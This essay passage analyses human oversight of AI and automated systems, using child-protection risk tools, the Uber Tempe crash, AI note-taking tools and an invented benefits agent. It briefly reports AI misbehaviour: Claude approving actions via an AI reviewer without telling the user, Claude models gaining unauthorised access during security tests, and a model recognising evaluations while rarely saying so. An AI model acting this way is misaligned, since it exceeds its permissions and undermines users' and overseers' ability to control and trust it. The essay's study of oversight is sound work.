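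Keeping a person as a second check behind the classifier would have added little in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so together they would have stopped 943. The testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed than on the others, so people and machines seem to find some of the same commands difficult. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may also look less closely at an action when they know a machine has already checked it.

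Screening can also make it unclear what the person is responsible for. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". An overseer in that position could have to answer for an action they never had the chance to refuse.

Whichever arrangement an organisation chooses, it can test whether its approver is really checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and planting faulty proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. Anthropic did essentially this with its testers. An organisation that relies on one named person could do the same during ordinary work, and should plant some of the faulty proposals late in a long session, when Anthropic's testers caught only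 one in 20.

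## Deployed AI systems with one responsible person

An employer can plant faulty proposals that it knows its overseer should refuse, but in most deployed systems nobody knows which proposals are faulty until something has gone wrong. A child protection office in Pennsylvania is a useful exception. Its risk-scoring tool malfunctioned for more than a year, and researchers could later compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

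### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation when someone reports abuse, but the county can decide whether to investigate most reports of neglect. For these, the tool uses county records about the people in the household to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether, within two years, the child would go into foster care or someone would report the family again.

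*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff used the tool. A call screener gathered the facts, judged the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report and the score and made the final decision. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, but the supervisor could still decide against an investigation by recording the reasons. Although two people looked at each case, one identifiable person therefore had authority over the decision.

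Until December 2017, a software fault replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so some families got the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Most of the errors were small. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and for about 30 per cent of the others. Among the families they visited in this range, investigators, who never see the score, opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the rest.

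Staff did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases given the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all cases given the label. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway, but the label clearly influenced staff even when it was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did so well on the low scores, but they suggest several reasons. Screeners had heard the call themselves, and they had both the access and the time to check the original records, where the missing information was intact. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and were free to disagree with it.

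This doesn't prove that anyone spotted an error. A screener who had already formed a view from the call and the records would have ended up closer to the correct score without suspecting that the displayed one was wrong. The arrangement resembles the Berlin image searches in which neither inspector could see the other's marks. But the staff weren't simply ignoring the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent.

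The tool still showed wrong scores for about 16 months. The screen displayed only a number, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if it had also displayed the inputs. But they also think staff might have trusted such a display and stopped opening the records. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight of single outputs was working, but systemic oversight of the tool was not.

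Screeners also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that nobody told them what later happened to the families, whether or not an investigator had visited.

### Did the staff correct the tool, or the tool the staff?

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and no others. The county pointed out data errors in their first analysis, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated it with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When staff made the decisions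 using the tool, the gap was 7.1 points.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives the example of a worker who checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought that a prison term ten years earlier had no bearing on the present. The tool could not identify information that was out of date or irrelevant to the call.

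A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because the risk to children may differ between groups. The correction also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0 per cent of the time and staff 46.5 per cent. In the corrected analysis, staff were right 50.4 per cent of the time and the tool 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

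Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use it that way. They compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction and found that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11. Most of the improvement came from the highest-risk cases, where the software set the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor changed it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have an interest in its success, but their result is compatible with the earlier one because staff may have reduced the tool's disparities while the tool made staff more consistent.

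Freedom to override can also make things worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. The judges were not required to record their reasons, and the pattern became visible only when an economist's methods were applied to many cases together. Allegheny's supervisors did have to record their reasons for overriding a mandatory label, so someone could at least have checked them.

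### The tool today

These results are fairly old, because both studies use decisions from 2015 to 2018 and the first version of the tool, which the county has since replaced more than once. The county still uses a version of the tool, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as a support for professional judgement.

The screen now guides staff more firmly. According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home, appears as a "high-risk protocol" without a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. A score of 12 or less, when every child is at least seven, appears as a "low-risk protocol" and defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

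Also, each year fewer screeners remember doing the job without a score, and that experience was one of the conditions behind the early results. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked there before the tool. The newer staff may be showing automation bias, or they may be making better use of the information.

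*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) also found that some screeners felt less free to disagree with the score than the rules suggested, because they felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners did not know which data the tool used, and a few reran it with slightly altered details to find out. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback about the tool. An office that wants its overseers to report a fault like the one in 2016 needs to avoid giving them that impression.

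### A team instead of one person

The strongest evidence that people can add something to a risk score comes from a Colorado county where teams used the score rather than individuals. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases that varied whether staff could consult a similar score. Teams of about five, led by a supervisor, reviewed the previous day's reports together, with only minutes for each family. One member typically looked up records while another took notes.

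Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. This is better evidence than a change in investigation rates, because hospital records don't depend on what the child protection office chooses to record.

The teams didn't achieve this by following the score. They looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available, but did not investigate more of the families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the tool decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have done on its own. They concluded that people with the tool would probably have done better.

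They suspect that the group discussion helped. But the trial had no comparison group in which one person used the score alone, so an agency considering a sole overseer can't tell from it how much the other four people contributed.

### A court report written with ChatGPT

The tool in Allegheny came with training, rules and a supervisor. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT, which the employer had not provided for the job. The state's information commissioner described the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024.

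The worker had used ChatGPT while writing a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. Someone had told child protection that the father used a doll for sexual purposes. The report cited the doll as evidence of the parents' strengths, on the grounds that they had given the child "age-appropriate toys". The commissioner found that the report played down the risk to the child, though this did not change the outcome of the case. The worker had also given sensitive personal details about the family to a company outside Australia.

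By most measures the worker was an ideal overseer, who knew the case, had the file, could delete any sentence and did not have to use ChatGPT at all. The mistake was also easy to see for anyone who knew what the doll meant. But nothing prompted the worker to read the text carefully. The department had no specific rules or training on tools like ChatGPT, and its ordinary controls did not catch the problem before the report reached the court.

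Nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, so the worker was not unusual in trying it. The commissioner ruled that the department had breached the state's privacy principles and ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar services for two years. A named overseer for each approved AI system would not have helped, because nobody had approved ChatGPT.

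### Notes that the social worker must check

Many British councils have given social workers approved AI tools that record a conversation and draft the notes or an assessment. The councils generally make the social worker responsible for the accuracy of these documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied these tools in 17 English and Scottish councils for *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026.

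Social workers told the researchers that the tools saved time and let them focus more on the person in front of them. They also described serious mistakes, including a summary that contained suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Social workers differed widely in how long they spent checking the drafts. Councils had evaluated the tools mainly for efficiency and had looked much less at how they affected people who receive care.

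A social worker checking such notes has a big advantage over most overseers because they were in the room. That advantage fades if they check the draft several days and ten visits later. False statements are also easier to notice than omissions. The social worker will probably notice if the draft mentions suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed, but may not notice if it leaves out a child's hesitation before answering.

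The main problem is that checking uses up time the tool was supposed to save. If a note takes 45 minutes to write by hand and a careful check of the draft takes 20, the tool saves 25 minutes. If a manager assumes it saves 40 and fills that time with more visits, the social worker has only five minutes to check the draft, whatever the policy requires.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of experts to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the system tended to get wrong. A social worker could do something similar by checking the statements about risk first, but only if somebody has worked out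 where the tool's errors tend to occur, which one social worker can't easily do from one caseload.

### One operator in a test car

The best-documented failure of a sole overseer occurred on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019.

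The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

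Uber had not designed the system to brake hard in an emergency, and left that to the operator. Whenever its own system was driving, Uber also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time by pressing the brake, but the system gave her no useful warning. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators found that a television programme was streaming on her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

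Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second handled the data and also watched the road. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. The Berlin experiments suggest that two people monitoring together may each do less, but the second person in a test car can also see whether the first is looking at a phone. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage, so by the time of the crash nobody was routinely checking that the operator was watching the road.

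The safety board gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. In 2019, however, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

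### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, published in 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

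Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both focused on what the operators did wrong, although the machines had given them confusing information. Munro made a similar point about blaming social workers after a child's death.

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's term, which describes people with limited control, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own state, and the will to do the job. Vasquez had the power to intervene, and watching the road would have given her the knowledge. But staying alert alone at night, in a car that rarely needs help, is hard for anyone, and Uber had removed the second person who might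 have made it easier. It is reasonable to blame her for using her phone and still think that prosecuting only her let Uber, the more powerful party, off lightly.

The person closest to an AI error doesn't always take the blame. In late 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a football match in Birmingham. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee in early January 2026 that the error came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Days later he wrote to the committee that the error had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

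The police inspectorate found that confirmation bias had led the force to favour evidence for the decision it already preferred. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that week. He had full authority over the force but did not know that anyone was using the AI and had not seen its output. Someone closer to the work could have checked the fixture in a minute, but evidently nobody did. Guildford was held accountable quickly, but only after the false match had gone into the evidence for the ban.

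### When an oversight rule makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules on human oversight can do harm even before anything goes wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws.

People mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections can introduce new errors or biases. The policies make this worse by giving governments a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have to justify or reject. A human at the end of the process makes a questionable system look safe, and officials and vendors can blame that person when it fails.

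The evidence from Allegheny partly contradicts the first claim, since staff did protect many families from scores that were too low. The second claim is harder to dismiss. The county answers concerns about its tool partly by stressing that people make the decisions, but a screener who can override one family's score can't decide which records the model should use. The Associated Press's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (January 2023) reported that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into whether the tool might discriminate against families with disabilities, a question that even an excellent screener could not settle by handling calls one at a time.

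Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it should also produce evidence that people can do that oversight. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. The agency would then name an overseer last, instead of using the appointment to justify adopting the algorithm.

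An agency can't easily collect such evidence without using the tool on real people, but it could limit this problem by running a randomised trial like the one in Colorado before adopting the tool everywhere. Uber could have tested its operators without risk to pedestrians by staging hazards on a closed track late in a long shift and counting how often an operator alone in the car braked in time.

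## How far the comparison between child protection and AI holds

An agency can test an AI tool before adopting it, but it can't easily test an oversight arrangement, because a rare disaster may take years to happen. Supporters of named overseers therefore use evidence from child protection, where disasters have already happened.

The case reviews partly support the claim that dangerous cases go unattended when responsibility is shared. The studies of named doctors and social workers give little support to the claim that naming one person fixes this. Applying this evidence to AI also assumes that overseeing an AI system is enough like protecting a child. That assumption needs to be tested separately, because the two could fail in similar ways and still need different remedies.

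### Who corresponds to whom

| In child protection | With an AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Child | People whom the system's output affects | Most are adults who can complain, if they know that AI was involved |
| Parents, or a dangerous young person | The AI system | Its builder can change it |
| Council, police, health services and schools | Provider, deployer and users | Some of them make money from the system |
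| Referral | Alert, complaint or request for approval | Software can produce them far faster than people do |
| Allocated worker | Named overseer | The worker has particular children to protect, the overseer a whole system to watch |
| Closing a case | Signing off a system or one of its outputs | Closing a case ends the watching, while signing off a system usually starts its use |

The most important difference is that an allocated worker is responsible for a particular child, while a named overseer is responsible for a whole system. A social worker can ask at each visit how the child is. The overseer of a benefits system can report that it is right 99 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the people in the other 1 per cent. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human control of AI for usually focusing on the professional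 who uses the system rather than the person subject to the decision. A strict equivalent of the allocated worker would be a caseworker for each claimant, but the organisation may have bought the software to avoid that expense.

Closing a child's case is more like deciding to monitor an AI system less after a few good months than like sign-off. Star Hobson's social workers closed her case a week before her death, which gives deployers at least a reason to be careful when they reduce monitoring.

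### Where the two are alike

Child protection and AI are most alike in how knowledge is divided among organisations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU AI Act, describes responsibility, control and knowledge as so fragmented that nobody involved has a complete view of the risks. Outside tools may be the hardest case. An AI agent might use another company's software to search records or send payments, but the Act does not treat the makers of such tools as providers of either the model or the AI system. English schools are in a similar position because they see a child most days but are not among the three safeguarding partners.

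In both fields, people look for rare serious harm among many harmless signals, but the likeness is limited because a software fault tends to produce the same error again and again. Regular checks of a sample of Allegheny County's risk scores against the original records might have exposed the fault in its tool, whereas a social worker can't find out that one child is in danger by sampling 30 others.

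Handovers lose information in both fields too, but an AI system can also change without any handover between people. When a provider replaces the underlying model, the overseer and the name on the screen stay the same, but the system's behaviour may change. Peter Connelly's social workers had a similar problem when his mother's boyfriend moved in without their knowledge. She denied having a boyfriend, whereas a deployer can at least require the provider by contract to announce updates.

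A parent or an AI system may also present well while being watched. Peter's mother kept most of her appointments, but his social worker saw a bruise on an unannounced visit. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, as the think tank IAPS reports in *Evaluation Awareness*. A deployer therefore needs to check samples of real work as well as test results, much as social workers make unannounced visits.

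### Where they differ

AI systems work fast and in many copies at once. Someone who needs three minutes to judge an output can get through 160 in an eight-hour day, while the system may produce thousands. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Speed therefore counts against relying on one person. Because the copies share their flaws, one flaw can reach thousands of people in a day, but one correction can also repair every copy, whereas no single correction in child protection can repair a thousand families.

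An overseer can also have far better records than a social worker, who sees an hour of family life and hears about the rest, often from the parents. Software can log everything an agent does. Such logs proved useful after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. The company learned of a fourth incident, from January, only after it came across the missed transcripts in August.

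Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for eight hours every day would have needed more than 50 years to read the flagged ones. Full logs are therefore more useful for investigating a known problem than for noticing a new one, unless another machine does most of the reading.

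This advantage may shrink. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

A deployer can also pause an AI system, whereas a council can't pause a family. After agents in one of its tests took action against real people, the AI Security Institute stopped its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But a test can wait longer than someone who needs help with the rent, and a council that no longer has the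 staff to process claims by hand may be unable in practice to pause its system.

An AI overseer's employer may profit from the system, whereas a council has a budget to protect but earns nothing from a dangerous household. Conflicting aims can cause problems even in a public body. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) describes a US agency that, before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, had to both encourage drilling and regulate its safety. Thompson thinks promoting drilling would probably have overshadowed regulating it even if officials had not been so close to the industry.

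Families' right to privacy limits what child protection agencies can share about them, as the ruling against Scotland's information-sharing rules showed. An AI system has no such right, but its logs may contain people's personal data, and its builder may treat the design as a trade secret. The deployer can negotiate access to the logs and design before signing the contract, which a social worker can't do with a parent.

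Some differences make an AI overseer's job easier than a social worker's, but only if the deployer keeps the logs, gives the overseer a stop button and secures the right to inspect. The differences that make the job harder, the system's speed and the employer's interest in it, are present from the start. An organisation that only appoints an overseer will therefore leave that person with mainly the disadvantages.

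### The problem of many hands

Child protection and AI share a difficulty that Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that the usual answers, which rely on hierarchy or on collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each person's own part.

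According to *Designing Responsibility*, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Nor is it usually an excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excused one employee, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

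Thompson thinks these tests can identify more of the people responsible than investigators usually do, but that these people's faults often add up to less than the disaster. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply to Thompson's 1980 article that such conclusions are too quick and result mainly from a faulty method.

An organisation setting up oversight doesn't have to settle that dispute. Thompson's practical proposal is to make particular people or bodies responsible for watching how the organisation is structured and getting its defects corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. This seems to support naming an overseer, but not by adding the duty to an existing job description, which Thompson says isn't enough. Thompson wants new posts whose holders are independent and well informed, and says the solution to many hands is, "ironically",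 to create more of them, with more precise duties.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what people need in order to control an autonomous system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to self-driving cars and propose two conditions that any autonomous system must meet.

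The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this condition. Its results were good, but it had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but has little control. Several people can meet the condition, and none of them has to be the one at the screen.

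### A council's benefits agent

In an invented case, a council uses an AI agent to manage claims for help with rent. One firm built the agent, and another hosts it and runs the software that converts claimants' documents into text. The agent asks claimants for evidence and proposes suspending a claim if none arrives in time. A council officer, the named overseer, approves or rejects each proposal.

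One day an update by the host stops the converter from reading photographs taken on certain phones. The agent treats an unreadable document as a missing one, so proposed suspensions rise from 60 a day to 150. The builder's engineers know that the agent does this and mention it in their technical notes. The host's staff see more conversion errors but don't know what the documents are for. The officer's screen shows only "no evidence received". She has two hours a day for approvals, so the time she has for each falls from two minutes to 48 seconds, and people who sent everything on time stop getting their money.

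By Thompson's tests, several people are responsible. The officer helped to cause the harm, but she didn't know about the fault and couldn't open the documents. Her excuse is weaker if suspensions stay at more than double their usual level for weeks and she asks nobody why. The engineers could have made the agent distinguish between unreadable and missing files. The host could have checked what its update did to customers' documents, and the manager who allowed the officer two hours should have expected hurried approvals. But only the officer's name is in the register, so she is the obvious person to take the blame as the "moral crumple zone".

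The agent also fails the tracking condition. The council wants to suspend a claim when the claimant has sent no evidence, but the agent suspends it when the converter has produced no text. The two usually coincide, as wolves and snow did. Even a more conscientious officer couldn't correct this, because the screen shows only the agent's mistaken conclusion. The builder could add a separate category for unreadable documents, or the council could make its upload page reject files the converter can't read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

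Tracing fails because nobody understands both the agent's limits and their own responsibility for its decisions. The engineers know the limits but assume that the council answers for the decisions. The officer knows that she answers for the suspensions but believes the agent can read whatever claimants send. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in warfare, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders who overestimate it. Something similar happened in Peter Connelly's case. The consultant who suspected deliberate injury didn't hold the case, and the social workers who held it came to see Peter as a clumsy child. The council made the officer aware that she was answerable by naming her, but it didn't give her the engineers' knowledge of the agent's limits.

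Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who should check before they fly that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. By the same reasoning, before accepting the role, the officer should have asked what the agent does with a document it can't read, and the builder should have made the answer easy to find. If she asked and nobody would tell her, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who refused.

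If the council lets the officer open the original documents, she can remedy this by checking five of the 150 daily suspensions at random, which takes 20 minutes a day at four minutes each. Ninety of the 150 are mistaken, so she has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake each day. This works because mistakes are so common. If only three of the 150 were wrong, she would find one on about one day in ten.

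The officer's job becomes harder if claimants start using their own AI agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The deployer controls less at each step. Suppose a claimant's agent gives the council's agent a false answer that the claimant never saw. The officer can stop the council's agent but has no authority over the claimant's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that current designs do not make clear who is responsible for what AI agents do, and leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent.

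### Alternatives to a single overseer

The council could divide the suspensions at random among three officers and tell each how many of their own approvals later proved wrong. In the Berlin experiments, people who shared a monitoring task kept up their effort when they expected to be told their individual results. Three officers also have more time than one and can cover for each other during leave. But someone has to audit the approvals to produce the feedback, and someone must have the power to stop the agent.

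Naming several overseers doesn't settle who does what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system used in hiring, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two formally designated overseers and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

Having a lead and a separate challenger helps more with fixed ideas than with heavy workloads. The lead makes the decisions, while the challenger looks for reasons the lead may be wrong and reports to someone else. Thompson explains that one person struggles to do both jobs because overseers get much of their knowledge from experience inside the organisation and from friends there, and those ties can make them less independent.

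After the Gulf oil spill, a national commission proposed adding a citizens' advisory council to the regulatory structure. A local advice charity could similarly provide a challenger for the benefits agent, as it might hear from claimants about their missing evidence before the officer noticed a pattern.

The challenger also needs a way to get a decision changed. Peter Connelly's team manager objected to sending him to a family friend, but a more senior manager overruled her. Thompson suggests rules for regular consultation between overseeing bodies and for which body takes priority when they conflict. The experiments on second checkers suggest that the challenger should form a view before seeing the lead's.

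Neither of these arrangements gives anyone the power to make the builder and the host disclose what they know. A named executive can refuse to sign or renew a contract without that information, and can hire more officers or switch the agent off. Trained monitors would watch the agent each day. But the executive depends on what the monitors and their managers report, as Haringey's director of children's services depended on her deputy.

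A senior title doesn't guarantee the necessary powers. The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating US intelligence. According to Thompson, the director never received the authority over budgets and staff needed to do the job. Thompson also warns that layers of oversight tend to duplicate one another's work, and that there is always the question of who oversees the top layer.

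The law could also hold the whole organisation liable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers harm from groups of AI agents, uses corporate law as a model because it holds the firm liable rather than individual employees. A claimant could then seek compensation without working out which employee made the mistake. Thompson accepts penalties for organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Liability also gives the council a reason to prevent mistakes, but the council still needs someone to open the documents.

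For this council, the best starting point is probably a named executive above trained monitors. The decisive facts are in two other firms' records, and only someone who controls the contracts can insist on seeing them. Each monitor could take a random share of the suspensions and get individual feedback. An outside challenger would be worth the extra cost if a mistaken suspension could lead to an eviction. This ranking is a judgement based on who can get which information, because neither the child protection evidence nor the laboratory experiments compare the three arrangements directly. A small firm that built its own AI tool and already holds all the records would have less reason to put an executive above the person monitoring it.
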